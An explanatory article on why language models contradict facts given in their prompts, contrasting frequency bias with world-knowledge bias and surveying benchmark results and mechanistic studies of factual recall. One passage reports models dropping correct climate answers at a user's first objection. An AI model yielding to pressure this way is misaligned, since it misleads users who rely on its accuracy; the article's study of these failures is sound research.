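# Why language models contradict facts stated in their prompt: common values in training data versus knowledge of the world

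## What does it mean for a model to contradict its prompt?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can draw an answer from the text it was trained on or from its prompt. The prompt is everything that the user, or an application acting for the user, gives the model. Usually the two sources agree, or the prompt fills a gap in what the model learned. Sometimes they disagree, and the model gives an answer that the prompt clearly rules out.

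This happened in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, but it kept answering that the year was 2024 and that he was trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the training data ran only through 2024 and that the model had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up the date, it gave the right year. A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, describes a case in which the model came across 2025 dates while working on a user's script and attributed them to a fault in the user's system clock.

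### Two sources for one answer

A language model is trained to predict text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of these steps, the weights hold many facts. For example, given the words "The capital of Hungary is", a model will probably continue with "Budapest" (an example from *Memory vs. Context?* by Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). Researchers call what a model stores this way its parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters.

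A prompt may contain a question, the earlier conversation, and documents fetched by a search tool. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls all of this contextual knowledge. Reading a prompt changes only the probabilities that the model gives to possible continuations, not the model's weights.

When the two sources disagree, they support different answers. Fouilhé and colleagues state in the prompt that the capital of Poland is London, ask for the capital of Poland, and compare the probability of "London" with the probability of "Warsaw". The log-odds, the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, give this comparison as a single number. If "London" gets 0.6 and "Warsaw" 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the log-odds (with natural logarithms) are about 0.69, in favour of the prompt. At zero the two answers are equally likely, and below zero "Warsaw" is more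 likely. Near zero, a small change in the probabilities is therefore enough to change the model's answer.

### Three footballers

Two different influences from training can push the log-odds below zero, and a footballer's preferred foot is a good attribute for telling them apart. The *stated value* is the one in the prompt. The *remembered value* is the one the model learned for this particular player. The *common value* is the one that occurs most often for this kind of attribute across all players in the training text. For footballers the common value is "right", since most favour the right foot.

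*Frequency bias* is the pull towards the common value. It acts even on a player whom the model has never met. *World-knowledge bias* is the pull towards the remembered value, and it needs a player whom the model knows. Three cases show how they come apart and how they get tangled:

| Player | Stated value | Remembered value | Common value | Model's wrong answer | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
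| An invented player | left | none | right | right | frequency bias |
| Lionel Messi | right | left | right | left | world-knowledge bias |
| A known right-footed player | left | right | right | right | either, or both |

The model has no remembered value for the invented player, so memory can't explain the answer "right". For Messi, the common value, "right", matches the prompt. Frequency bias would therefore have helped the model answer correctly, and the answer "left" means that the remembered value outweighed both the prompt and the bias. For the known right-footed player, the answer "right" could come from either memory or frequency bias, because the remembered value and the common value are the same.

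Suppose, as a simplification, that the influences add up on the log-odds scale. Let *s* be the strength of the prompt's push toward the stated value, *f* the pull of the common value and *m* the pull of the remembered value. The model calls the invented player right-footed only if *f* is greater than *s*, and calls Messi left-footed only if *m* is greater than *s* + *f*. For the known right-footed player, an error requires only that *f* + *m* be greater than *s*. If *s* is 1 and *f* and *m* are each 0.6, the model gets the invented player right (1 against 0.6) and Messi right (1.6 against 0.6), but the known right-footed player wrong (1 against 1.2). Real models need not add influences this neatly, but the example shows that a model can pass the first two cases and fail the third, so a pass on Messi does not prove that memory plays no part.

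The mixed case is also the most common, because most entities have the common value. If three quarters of well-known players are right-footed and someone reverses the preferred foot of a hundred of them, 75 of the resulting prompts are mixed cases and only 25 resemble Messi's. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, alter preferred foot and other attributes in this kind of test on football tables. They plan to check whether wrong answers match the original database, as a sign of "knowledge intrusion". For preferred foot, the original value would mostly be "right", which is also the answer that frequency bias predicts.

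How easily we can tell whether a model is using knowledge of the world or a common value from its training data depends on the attribute. No single city is the capital of many countries, so a model that answers "Warsaw" when its prompt gives London as Poland's capital is fairly clearly using what it learned about Poland. The two are harder to separate when an attribute has few possible values and one is dominant. The Gemini 3 episode also looks like a mix of the two. In training text that stops in 2024, "2024" is the latest year the model could have learned as the present one, and it is probably also a far more common answer than "2025".

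Frequency bias and world-knowledge bias are worth separating even when they produce the same wrong answer, because a fix for one can leave the other in place. Suppose a developer replaces the player's name with "Player 17" before the prompt reaches the model. This removes the cue for the remembered value and, with it, most of the world-knowledge bias. Frequency bias doesn't depend on the name, so errors it causes will remain.

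The same two patterns occur outside sport. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. Text often associates short distances with walking, whatever the errand, and here that general association overrides the fact that a car wash requires a car. Their other example describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as candidates. A model may still pick Einstein because of the specific link between him and that theory. In both examples the model has to infer the answer from the prompt instead of copying it, so they are looser examples of contradicting a prompt than the footballer cases.

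Hu and colleagues trace both errors to associations that are frequent in training text, though they could not measure those frequencies for the commercial models they tested. They also checked whether models prefer famous names and found the opposite. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, GPT-5.2 with high thinking effort erred 8.20% of the time when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two and 13.52% of the time when the wrong candidate was not. The difference was in the same direction for all eight model settings. "Frequency" in frequency bias therefore refers to how often a value appears as an answer, not to the fame of the person asked about.

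A model also has to remember a value before that value can override the prompt. Researchers can check this with a no-context baseline, which means asking the same question with no relevant fact in the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues did this for book authors, GPT-2 and the versions of Pythia (a family of open research models) with up to 2.8 billion parameters got none right. Those models rarely contradicted a false statement about an author, but they had no remembered answer to replace it with.

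### Errors that look similar

A disagreement between the prompt and parametric knowledge is usually called *context-memory conflict*. It is one of three kinds of knowledge conflict in the survey by Xu and colleagues. *Inter-context conflict* is a disagreement within the prompt, such as between two retrieved documents. *Intra-memory conflict* is a disagreement within the weights, which appears when a model answers the same question differently after it is reworded.

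Frequency bias fits this scheme awkwardly. The weights hold no fact about an invented player, only a regularity about footballers in general, so the prompt has no remembered fact to conflict with. Broadening "parametric knowledge" to include the regularity would place both biases under context-memory conflict, but the label would then no longer distinguish between them.

If a prompt contains two conflicting documents, a model that follows either one has still followed its prompt. Which one it follows may have little to do with their content. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports a consistent bias towards earlier evidence in tests of seven models on a dataset of 5,781 samples. The effects of frequency bias and world-knowledge bias are clearest when the prompt contains one relevant statement and nothing that contradicts it.

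Misreading and weak reasoning are harder to rule out. A model may read the wrong row of a table or subtract incorrectly, and so give a wrong answer that has nothing to do with training. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the real people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, and put matching questions to nine models. Every model did worse on the invented versions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6's score falling from 95.67% to 92.30%. But when models failed a reasoning question about an invented version, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, depending on the model.

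This count does not establish that override is rare in general, because with the familiar names gone, the documents contained little that could call up a remembered value. The count also includes only matches with the original answer, so it misses slips towards other common values. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only about half of the entities, leaving familiar names beside altered facts, accuracy fell below its level in the fully invented versions, as one would expect if memory were interfering.

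When an attribute has two values, testing both helps distinguish carelessness from frequency bias. Suppose prompts describe some invented players as left-footed and others as right-footed. Careless errors occur about equally in both directions, but a model with frequency bias changes left-footed to right-footed far more often than the reverse.

A model can also fail to use a fact in a long prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a passage about plant-cell biology between the false statement about a capital and the question. In Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, answers followed the statement less often as the passage got longer. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the share of answers that followed the statement instead rose from 29% with no passage to 93% with a 128-token passage. In newer families, a passage of that length often lowered the share, by as much as 28.2 percentage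 points in Qwen3 models and 38.8 in Ministral-3 models. Distance and override are thus not fully separate, since memory can influence the answer more when the statement influences it less. Moving the statement right beside the question is an easy way to check for a distance effect, because an error that remains after the move was not caused by distance.

Yielding to a user's pressure is close to the opposite failure. The model starts with a correct answer and drops it because the user objects, so it follows the prompt when it shouldn't. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to correct answers about climate from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. A model may well have both faults, and training it to resist users' objections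 could plausibly make it worse at accepting true corrections.

### When contradicting the prompt is right

A model can be right to contradict its prompt. Suppose the prompt contains a web page that calls Messi right-footed. The model should answer "right-footed" if the user asks how the page describes him. If the user asks which foot Messi actually prefers, the model should answer "left" and ideally add that the page is wrong.

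Context-memory conflict has two main causes, which call for opposite behaviour. The first is that facts change after training ends, in which case the model should give priority to the prompt. For example, Argentina's men were football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model with older training data needs to accept the news. The second is that a prompt can contain misinformation, or instructions that an attacker has planted in a document, in which case the model should not trust everything it reads. Xu and colleagues conclude that blind faithfulness to either source is undesirable, and argue that proposed remedies pursue contradictory goals because those remedies ignore the cause of the conflict. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the model should notice the conflict, locate it and give both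 answers. That suits an open question about the world, but is less useful to someone querying a company database, who wants the value in the table.

This leaves many of the standard tests ambiguous. The question about Poland does not specify whether the model should report what it has just read or what is actually true, and "Warsaw" is correct in the real world. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points by rephrasing the question while keeping the false statement fixed. Wang and Liu remove the ambiguity by telling the model to use only the tables in the prompt, so an answer from memory is an error even if it is true.

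## How often do current models override what the prompt says?

Current models rarely override a single plain statement. In a 2026 test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the stated value more than 98% of the time when the prompt contained one false sentence and a question. Other studies have found that models give the remembered value instead in a quarter or even half of cases. These rates differ mostly because the tests differ in how convincing the false statement is, whether the model has already given its own answer, how well known the fact is, what the instructions say, and how much reasoning lies between the statement and the answer.

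The override rate also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives the prompt's value 50 times, the remembered value 20 times and something else 30 times. Its follow rate, the share of answers that match the prompt, is 50%, but only 20 of the remaining 50 answers came from memory and count as overrides. Several papers instead report a memorisation ratio, which excludes the 30 answers that match neither value. Here it is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 29%.

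### Swapped names and fluent passages

Many of the high figures come from older models and a crude way of making false statements. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) took questions paired with a passage containing the answer and replaced that answer with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

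They mainly tested T5, a Google model from before ChatGPT, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on question answering. Its memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data and 27.1% on new questions whose answers also appeared in that data, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. So fine-tuning probably supplied much of what T5 "remembered", though the gap doesn't show whether T5 recalled particular facts or favoured answers it had practised giving. On questions close to the fine-tuning data, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

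The fine-tuning data explains part of this. Each question came with a passage from a search system, but some passages did not contain the answer, so T5 sometimes had to rely on memory to answer correctly. When Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned it only on passages that contained the answer, the ratio dropped sharply.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names were also too easy to spot. In their example, a sentence says that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, so the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. Instead of swapping names, they had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a false answer. One passage calls Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and describes a royal palace, museums and galleries there.

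They then tried both methods on the same eight models. The models often kept the remembered value when names were swapped, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but mostly switched to the prompt's value when given fluent passages. When the prompt contained two fluent false passages and no true one, the memorisation ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about films, books, people and places, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. It ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% across the eight models. This is good evidence that coherence matters, because the models and the kind of question stayed the same.

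When the prompt contained one passage supporting the remembered value and one contradicting it, ChatGPT's ratio changed to 43.0% and GPT-4's to 65.4%. These ratios measure which passage a model follows, not how often it overrides the prompt, because the prompt now supports both answers.

### One false sentence, five models

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) contrasts the two older studies, with 47% of answers coming from memory in one and 96% coming from the prompt in the other, and argues that researchers have been comparing different situations. In the first "regime", the prompt contains one source and nothing brings up the model's own answer. In the second, the model's answer and a contradicting source are both present. In the third, the task determines which source should take priority.

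The test used 450 PopQA questions, five models and 9,970 calls. Each false sentence gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director for a film. In the simplest condition, the prompt contained only that sentence and the question. A second version added "You said" and the model's earlier answer. A third presented the exchange as a conversation, with the model's answer in its earlier turn and the user then reporting that a new source disagreed. A final version, used on 100 of the questions, included an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

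| Model | Correct with no context | Follows a lone false sentence | Follows after "You said" | Follows after its own earlier turn | Follows when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
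| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The first column is a reason for caution, since a model can't override the prompt with a fact it never learned, and the models had no correct answer of their own for about half of the questions. But missing knowledge doesn't explain the near-perfect scores of the leading models. On the third of questions about the best-known subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 still followed the lone false sentence 98.7% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick followed it only 72.0% of the time on those questions, compared with 94.7% on the third about the least-known subjects.

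DeepSeek V3's 53.4% also needs careful interpretation. In that condition, 25.5% of its answers matched neither value, often because it hedged, and it kept its earlier answer in roughly a fifth of cases.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the conversation's large effect to the model's memory, which works against the document once the model has committed to an answer. However, the earlier answer is also text in the prompt, so the model may be staying consistent with what it has already written. The fall from 99.1% to 85.1% therefore overstates the effect of memory alone by an unknown amount. Putting a random wrong answer in the model's earlier turn would help measure that amount.

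Models followed false sentences less often when the subject was popular, which suggests that memory does play a part. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. In the conversation condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the least-viewed group and 71.7% of the most-viewed. GPT-5.5 went from 94.6% to 71.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 84.6% to 53.8%. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts, but its results table assigns it to obscure ones.) Across the five models, each increase in page views of about 2.7-fold cut the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%. If the models were only staying consistent with an earlier turn, the subject's popularity should matter less, though a model may also have answered obscure questions more tentatively to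 begin with.

Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 96.0% for the least-viewed group to 94.5% for the most-viewed. The effect was statistically significant in one analysis but not in another that kept hedged answers as a separate category.

Page views are a proxy for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Jeripity Venkata also wanted to measure how consistently the training data gave that fact, and used the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The two measures were uncorrelated (r = −0.002), and only page views predicted resistance to the false sentence. This is only weak evidence that exposure and consistency are unrelated. Edit counts are a poor measure of whether sources disagree on a fact, such as who directed a film, because they include new translations, fixed links and changes to other facts. PopQA also consists mostly of facts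 that don't change, and Jeripity Venkata notes that consistency may matter more for facts that do, such as who holds an office.

Changing the instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the same sentence only 6.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 7.6%. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 were much worse at following this instruction.

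Prompts in other tests fall between these extremes. One prompt in *FutureBench* (2026) tells the model to prefer the context when it conflicts with the model's knowledge. Another tells it to check first whether the context is reliable, and to use its own knowledge if not. The same answer could be an error under the first prompt and correct under the second, so a published rate is hard to interpret without the prompt's wording.

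### When the answer takes several steps

All of these tests place the false value right beside the question, which rarely happens when a model works from a company's database. Wang and Liu built a benchmark, ContraTable, to see what happens when a model has to combine facts from several tables. Each of its 214 questions appears once with real football data and once with altered data that changes countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums, and players' birth dates or preferred feet.

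Sixty-one questions are simple lookups, such as which capital a table lists for a country. Another 79 need a join, or following a link from one table to another. For example, to find the capital of a player's country of citizenship, the model must look up the country in the player table and then its capital in the country table. The remaining 74 involve reasoning about time, such as whether a player's club on a given date was on the same continent as the player's country of citizenship.

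GPT-5.4-Mini answered every lookup correctly in both versions. On joins it fell from 75 correct answers to 67 when the data changed, and on questions about time from 57 to 43. In percentage points, its losses were 0, 10.13 and 18.92. Wang and Liu take this widening gap as a sign that models fall back on familiar knowledge as the reasoning gets harder. The other models complicate that account:

| Model | Loss on lookups | Loss on joins | Loss on questions about time |
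|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0 | 10.13 | 18.92 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −1.64 | 6.33 | 5.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.64 | 20.25 | 10.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.67 | 43.04 | 9.46 |

GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose accuracy loss grows at both steps. For most of the others, the loss is largest on joins. Even with real data, weaker models fail many of the questions about time, so they have less accuracy to lose.

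The number of altered values in each question may explain the pattern without any effect from harder reasoning. A lookup uses one altered value, a join often uses two, and a question about time can use three or more. If a model had a 5% chance of overriding any one value, whatever the question, it would override at least one of three values about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). A perfect score on 61 lookups is just about compatible with that 5% rate. Comparing questions with the same number of altered values but different amounts of reasoning would show whether harder reasoning also has an effect.

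A loss of accuracy also doesn't show how often models override the prompt, because they can get answers wrong for other reasons. On the invented documents of Tighidet and colleagues, one model's accuracy fell by 15.7 points on one type of question, even though models seldom fell back on the real-world answer. Wang and Liu read the explanations that models gave for changed answers and found many that appealed to real-world facts, but they don't report how many.

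The altered tables don't separate the two biases either, because for most players the original preferred foot is also the common value. The published accuracies are grouped by question level, so they don't show whether models did worse on attributes with one dominant value than on attributes like capitals. Wang and Liu also leave a no-context baseline to future work.

A model can also fail by following the prompt too far. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) illustrates this with the question of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model must set aside the learned fact that Paris is in France but still use the learned fact that the tower is in Paris. A model that answers "France" has ignored the prompt. If the premise instead puts New York in Canada, the tower is still in France,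 and a model that answers "Canada" has followed the prompt too far.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking were tested on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing gives 50%. Both models scored between 90% and 100% when the premise agreed with their prior knowledge. Without extra training, they scored 60% to 75% when the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. When the premise contradicted their prior knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%.

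That last figure doesn't mean that the models overrode half of the premises, because a model can score 50% on yes-or-no questions by guessing, by mixing both kinds of failure, or by always using memory if memory happens to be right half the time. Some of the questions are also debatable. One premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain then promotes the growth of cacti. A careful reader could hesitate because the expanding desert would still be getting excessive rain.

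Yamin and colleagues saw over-following more clearly in small models that they trained from scratch on invented facts. After fine-tuning on hypothetical premises, these models quickly learned to repeat whatever name the premise contained. They never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises, even though a third of the fine-tuning examples contained one. Such a model would get a perfect score on a benchmark where the prompt is always right and relevant.

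### Models that reason before answering

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect a conflict. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, tested whether they use it. They collected 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as the baseball player Juan Soto's move to the New York Mets, and a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces. A model whose training data predates the move should accept a passage about it but doubt one that gives Soto a new birthplace. They instructed the models to evaluate the passage critically and decide whether to rely on it.

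Six reasoning models usually relied on the prompt. For stable facts, they gave the prompt's false value between 57.8% and 94.0% of the time. For facts that had changed, they gave the new value between 51.5% and 83.2% of the time and repeated the answer they had given without context between 5.3% and 19.1% of the time. The 5.3% to 19.1% range is the closer measure of harmful override, because the prompt was right and memory was usually out of date. It is a slight overestimate, since a few of the answers given without context were already correct.

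OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B accepted false passages least often, but it also kept its old answer most often when the passage was true, so its resistance did not depend much on whether the passage was true.

Wallat and colleagues used another model to check 1,000 chains of written reasoning about false passages from each of two models, half of them on questions the model had answered correctly without context. Only 16.8% of Qwen-3-8B's chains mentioned a conflict, compared with 42.3% of GPT-OSS-120B's. GPT-OSS-120B identified whether the fact was of a kind that changes in 79.0% of cases, but used this to settle the conflict in only 3.5%. Giving the model the current date and the end date of its training data raised its accuracy on changed facts from 63.7% to 70.6%, but made almost no difference to how often it accepted false passages.

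Newer commercial models still tend to go along with a false document, according to *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026). Luo, Rath and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. To avoid asking about facts the models didn't know, they kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. This left 86 questions on health, economics and psychology from their own set. The models then read a document arguing for a wrong answer before choosing among several options.

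In most cases the models adopted the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own more often than the other three. The exception was FaithEval, an older benchmark, where the models mostly rejected the false claims, which are often obviously absurd. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding three years earlier, using swapped names, that models override implausible statements far more often than plausible ones.

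A choice between two answers also doesn't show whether the model warned the user, and a warning might be what the user most wants. Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's knowledge. The Gemini model and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave to the user. When Luo and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most likely to refuse high-stakes requests. GPT-5.4 more often completed the task while correcting the error.

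## How does knowledge about a particular entity override a stated fact?

Jeripity Venkata found that models more often answer from their weights instead of the prompt when the subject is well known. This is partly because a name alone is enough to trigger recall. By the end of the question, the model may have retrieved one answer from its weights and another from the prompt.

### From a name to an answer

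A language model keeps a list of numbers, called a representation, for each token in the prompt, and each of the model's layers updates it in two ways. Attention carries information between tokens, while feed-forward sublayers work on each token separately. Researchers can get a rough idea of what a representation contains by checking which words it would make most probable if the model stopped at that layer.

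Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this with two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They gave each model about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They describe recall in three steps:

1. The early layers add facts about the subject to the last token of its name. In GPT-J, for example, the representation of "Joe Montana" came to favour words such as "NFL", "quarterback" and "football".
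2. The last token of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer, picks up the relation in question, such as "is owned by".
3. Attention uses that relation to extract the matching fact from the name's representation.

The facts come mostly from the weights, since the name's tokens hold few of them at the start. Geva and colleagues found that before the first layer, only 4.1% of the 50 top-ranked words for the average of the name's tokens in GPT-2, and 11.5% in GPT-J, also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 did. They also found that blocking the last token of the prompt from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%.

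Models recall facts about athletes in the same way, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). The first layers combine the parts of the name at its last token, and the next ones turn the name into a representation from which later layers can easily read the athlete's sport. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified components that respond to the subject and extract facts about it even when the question concerns something else. Other components respond to the relation, and the model adds up all of their contributions. So when a prompt says Messi is right-footed, his name is still a cue for "left".

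The stated value gets its support from copying, which can happen even when the statement is negated. Fouilhé and colleagues compared "The capital of Poland is London" with "The capital of Poland is *not* London". The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, preferred the stated city in 96% of the ordinary prompts and 97% of the negated ones. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, adding "not" lowered the share from 51% to 9%. Giving the false statement twice raised the share to 85–97% in every Pythia model.

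It is less clear whether the effects of memory and copying simply add up, as the footballer example assumed. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines whether some components favour the remembered answer by suppressing copying. If so, they would also suppress the copying of true statements from the prompt, and the effects of the prompt and memory would not be independent.

### Counting countries in the training data

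Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested whether the outcome depends on how often the names involved appear in a model's training data. They gave Pythia and GPT-2 models prompts like the one about Poland and London. They paired countries with one another's capitals and included a few alternative names, which produced 62,992 prompts. They counted an answer containing "London" as taken from the prompt and one containing "Warsaw" as recalled from training.

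Pythia's training data is the Pile, a public collection of 210 million documents, so Yu and colleagues could search it for each name. They counted how often the country appears (subject frequency), how often the stated city appears (value frequency), and how often a country and its capital appear in the same document (co-occurrence). They then sorted the prompts into ten equal groups by each count.

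The models gave a country's real capital more often when the country was more frequent. Larger models also gave more remembered answers, first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones. When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia gave the remembered capital in 10.8% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 67.1% of prompts about the most frequent tenth.

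The effect of model size is less regular than it looked in 2023, when the largest Pythia model tested had 2.8 billion parameters. In the repeat of that test, the same model gave the remembered answer about 64% of the time, but the 6.9-billion and 12-billion versions did so only about 34% and 44% of the time.

Fouilhé and colleagues ran a no-context baseline, in which every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters got at least 85% of the capitals right. This suggests that these models generally knew the capitals of rare countries.

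That is too many for missing knowledge to explain the whole effect. Suppose that memory won 67.1% of the time for every capital that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia knew, however rare the country. To produce the lower figures in the other nine groups, the model would have to lack about 42% of the capitals, when the baseline allows for at most 15%. So frequent countries seem to exert a stronger pull, and not just to have a better chance of being in memory at all. (The baseline used a slightly different wording, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.)

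*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar entities, using a "susceptibility score" that measures how much context changes a model's answers. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact doesn't fully explain whether a model learns or forgets it, so frequency is only a rough measure of what a model has learned. For facts that appeared more than ten times, models that answered correctly had seen a slightly larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". The difference was larger for facts that appeared more than a thousand times.

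### Why were famous cities harder to insert?

Yu and colleagues also sorted the prompts by the stated city and found that the more frequent the city, the less often the models adopted it. If the models simply preferred common words, "Beijing" should be easier to insert as Poland's capital than "Palikir", the capital of Micronesia.

The choice of countries can't explain this, because each city appeared with nearly every country. The result also doesn't rule out a preference for common words in the models. Such a preference would shift the log-odds towards "Beijing", but something else could shift them further the other way.

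One possible cause is the city's association with its own country. If a name triggers recall, "Beijing" should bring up China, and probably the fact that Beijing is China's capital, which doesn't fit a statement about Poland. "Palikir" may bring up very little, so nothing would interfere with copying it. On this account, a city's fame matters only because famous capitals are strongly associated with famous countries.

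The published results can't separate the effect of the stated city's frequency from the effect of its co-occurrence with its own country. Yu and colleagues measured both and found that models adopt the stated city less often as either one rises, but they never held one constant while varying the other. The counts also overlap, since every document that mentions both Beijing and China also counts as a mention of Beijing.

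Unusual capitals could help show whether models resist a stated capital because its name is common or because they associate it with another country. The capital of Seychelles is Victoria, a common name that usually refers to a queen, an Australian state or some other place. If the name's frequency matters, models should resist "The capital of Poland is Victoria" about as strongly as they resist other common names. If its tie to Seychelles matters, they should adopt Victoria almost as readily as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Cities that are not capitals would also help. Chicago is a very frequent name, but it is not the capital of any country, so the model has no competing fact of the same kind.

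In the repeat, Fouilhé and colleagues placed Wikipedia text about the stated city's own country between the false statement and the question, with the capital's name removed. If the tie between a city and its country makes models less likely to adopt the false statement, a passage about the United Kingdom should make them less likely to name London as Poland's capital. Such passages instead made the Pythia models more likely to answer with the stated city, though not significantly more than a passage about an unrelated country did. This is slight, indirect evidence against the tie having that effect, but the passage may also have made the word "London" more probable and so hidden an effect in the other direction.

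A third explanation, which involves neither count, is that a remembered word is more likely to override a stated word that resembles it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) sorted 10,000 prompts by how similar the stated and remembered words were, based on the contexts in which words appear. The more similar they were, the more often the remembered word overrode the stated one. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, this happened almost 45% of the time in the most similar group. London and Warsaw probably appear in similar kinds of text, such as reports on diplomacy, while Palikir rarely appears in any. The remembered capital could therefore override a famous stated city because the two are similar. To rule this out, a test would have to compare stated cities of different frequency that are equally similar to the remembered capital.

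Yu and colleagues made the city pattern disappear by reversing the effect of one attention head (a component that carries information between tokens), but nearly all the remembered answers disappeared with it, so there was little left to compare. Fouilhé and colleagues break down their results only by the country in the question, so the evidence for an effect of the stated city still comes from small models from 2023 and earlier. The cause of that effect is unknown.

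### Thirty-one models in 2026

The repeat covered 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. The training data for most of these models is not public, so Fouilhé and colleagues estimated each country's frequency from a general mix of web pages, news and Wikipedia. They counted a model as fitting the 2023 pattern if the rank correlation between a country's frequency and the share of remembered answers was at least 0.3, and if that share was at least 5 percentage points higher in the most frequent tenth of countries than in the rarest tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions.

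| Model | Remembered answers, rarest tenth | Remembered answers, most frequent tenth | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.8% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

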